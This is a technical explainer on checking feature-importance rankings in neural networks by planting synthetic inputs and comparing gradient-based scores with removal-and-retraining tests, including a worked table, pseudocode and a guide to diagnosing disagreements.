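BlockMNIST is informative because its designers knew the right answer. Anyone with a ranking to check can get a similar advantage by adding a few artificial inputs to their own data. Let a, b and c be independent signals, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and add all three to the target. Then give the network these inputs:

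- a, a plain predictive input
- n, random numbers with no relation to the target
- b and an exact copy of b
- 10c, a predictive input in different units

All three signals are equally important by construction. If the target is just a + b + c, a linear model trained from zero weights gives these results:

| Input | Weight gradient at the start | Input gradient after training | Rise in loss, without retraining | Rise in loss, after retraining |
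|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b or its copy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| b and its copy together | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10c | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weight gradient ranks input 10c first, but the input gradient ranks it last among the predictive inputs. Both removal tests rank it equal to input a. When the inputs are standardised, both gradients also equal 1 for 10c.

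On real data, each planted signal should be about as strong as a typical useful input. A classifier has no numerical target to add to, so each predictive input can instead be made to agree with the label in, say, 75 per cent of examples, with independent errors. The networks in this test are only for checking the method, because the planted inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available in use.

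The full procedure is:

```
for each optimiser (plain gradient descent, and the one in real use):
    for each of 5 random starts:
        train on all inputs; log weight gradients and movement
        compute input gradients of the finished network
        replace a, n, b, 10c, then b with its copy, by their means;
            record the rise in loss each time
        for each of the same five removals:
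            retrain without those inputs and keep the same log
compare every ranking with both removal tests
```

This takes 60 training runs, so a smaller version of the model or a sample of the data is sensible for a large network. The spread in scores between random starts shows how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

After the planted inputs, the same comparisons can be made on real ones, in groups if there are too many to remove one by one. It is worth including the top, the bottom and a random selection of the ranking, as in DiffROAR. Different disagreements suggest different faults:

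| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 10c and a get very different scores | Units of measurement | Standardise the inputs |
| n scores as high as a predictive input | Too few examples, or averaging sizes instead of signed gradients | Use the noise-corrected size of the mean gradient |
| Retraining without either copy costs nothing, but retraining without both does | Redundancy | Rank the copies as one group |
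| The weight gradient is small late in training, but removal from the trained model hurts | The network has already learned the input | Use early gradients or total movement |
| The weight gradient is large late in training, but removal from the trained model costs little | The network is only starting to use the input | Train for longer and repeat the removal |
| The starting gradient is near zero, but retraining without the input hurts | The input is a suppressor or matters in combination | Remove it together with its likely partners |
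| The input gradient is large, but removal costs little | Sensitivity to small changes only, or feature leakage | Try larger, realistic changes |
| The input gradient is small, but removal hurts | Saturation | Use integrated gradients or larger changes |
| Removal hurts much more without retraining than with it, and there is no copy | Partial substitutes, or unfamiliar replacement values | Check the retraining log, and replace with shuffled values instead of the mean |
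| The order changes between random starts | Differences smaller than the variation between runs | Average more runs and report ties |
| The order changes between optimisers | The score reflects the optimiser's rule for step sizes | Score the actual updates as well |

Each planted signal predicts the target by itself, so a method that ranks them correctly could still miss inputs that matter only in combination. Where such inputs are plausible, the test can add two more random ±1 inputs and include their product in the target. Removing either one and retraining a nonlinear network should raise the loss, even if the ranking misses both.
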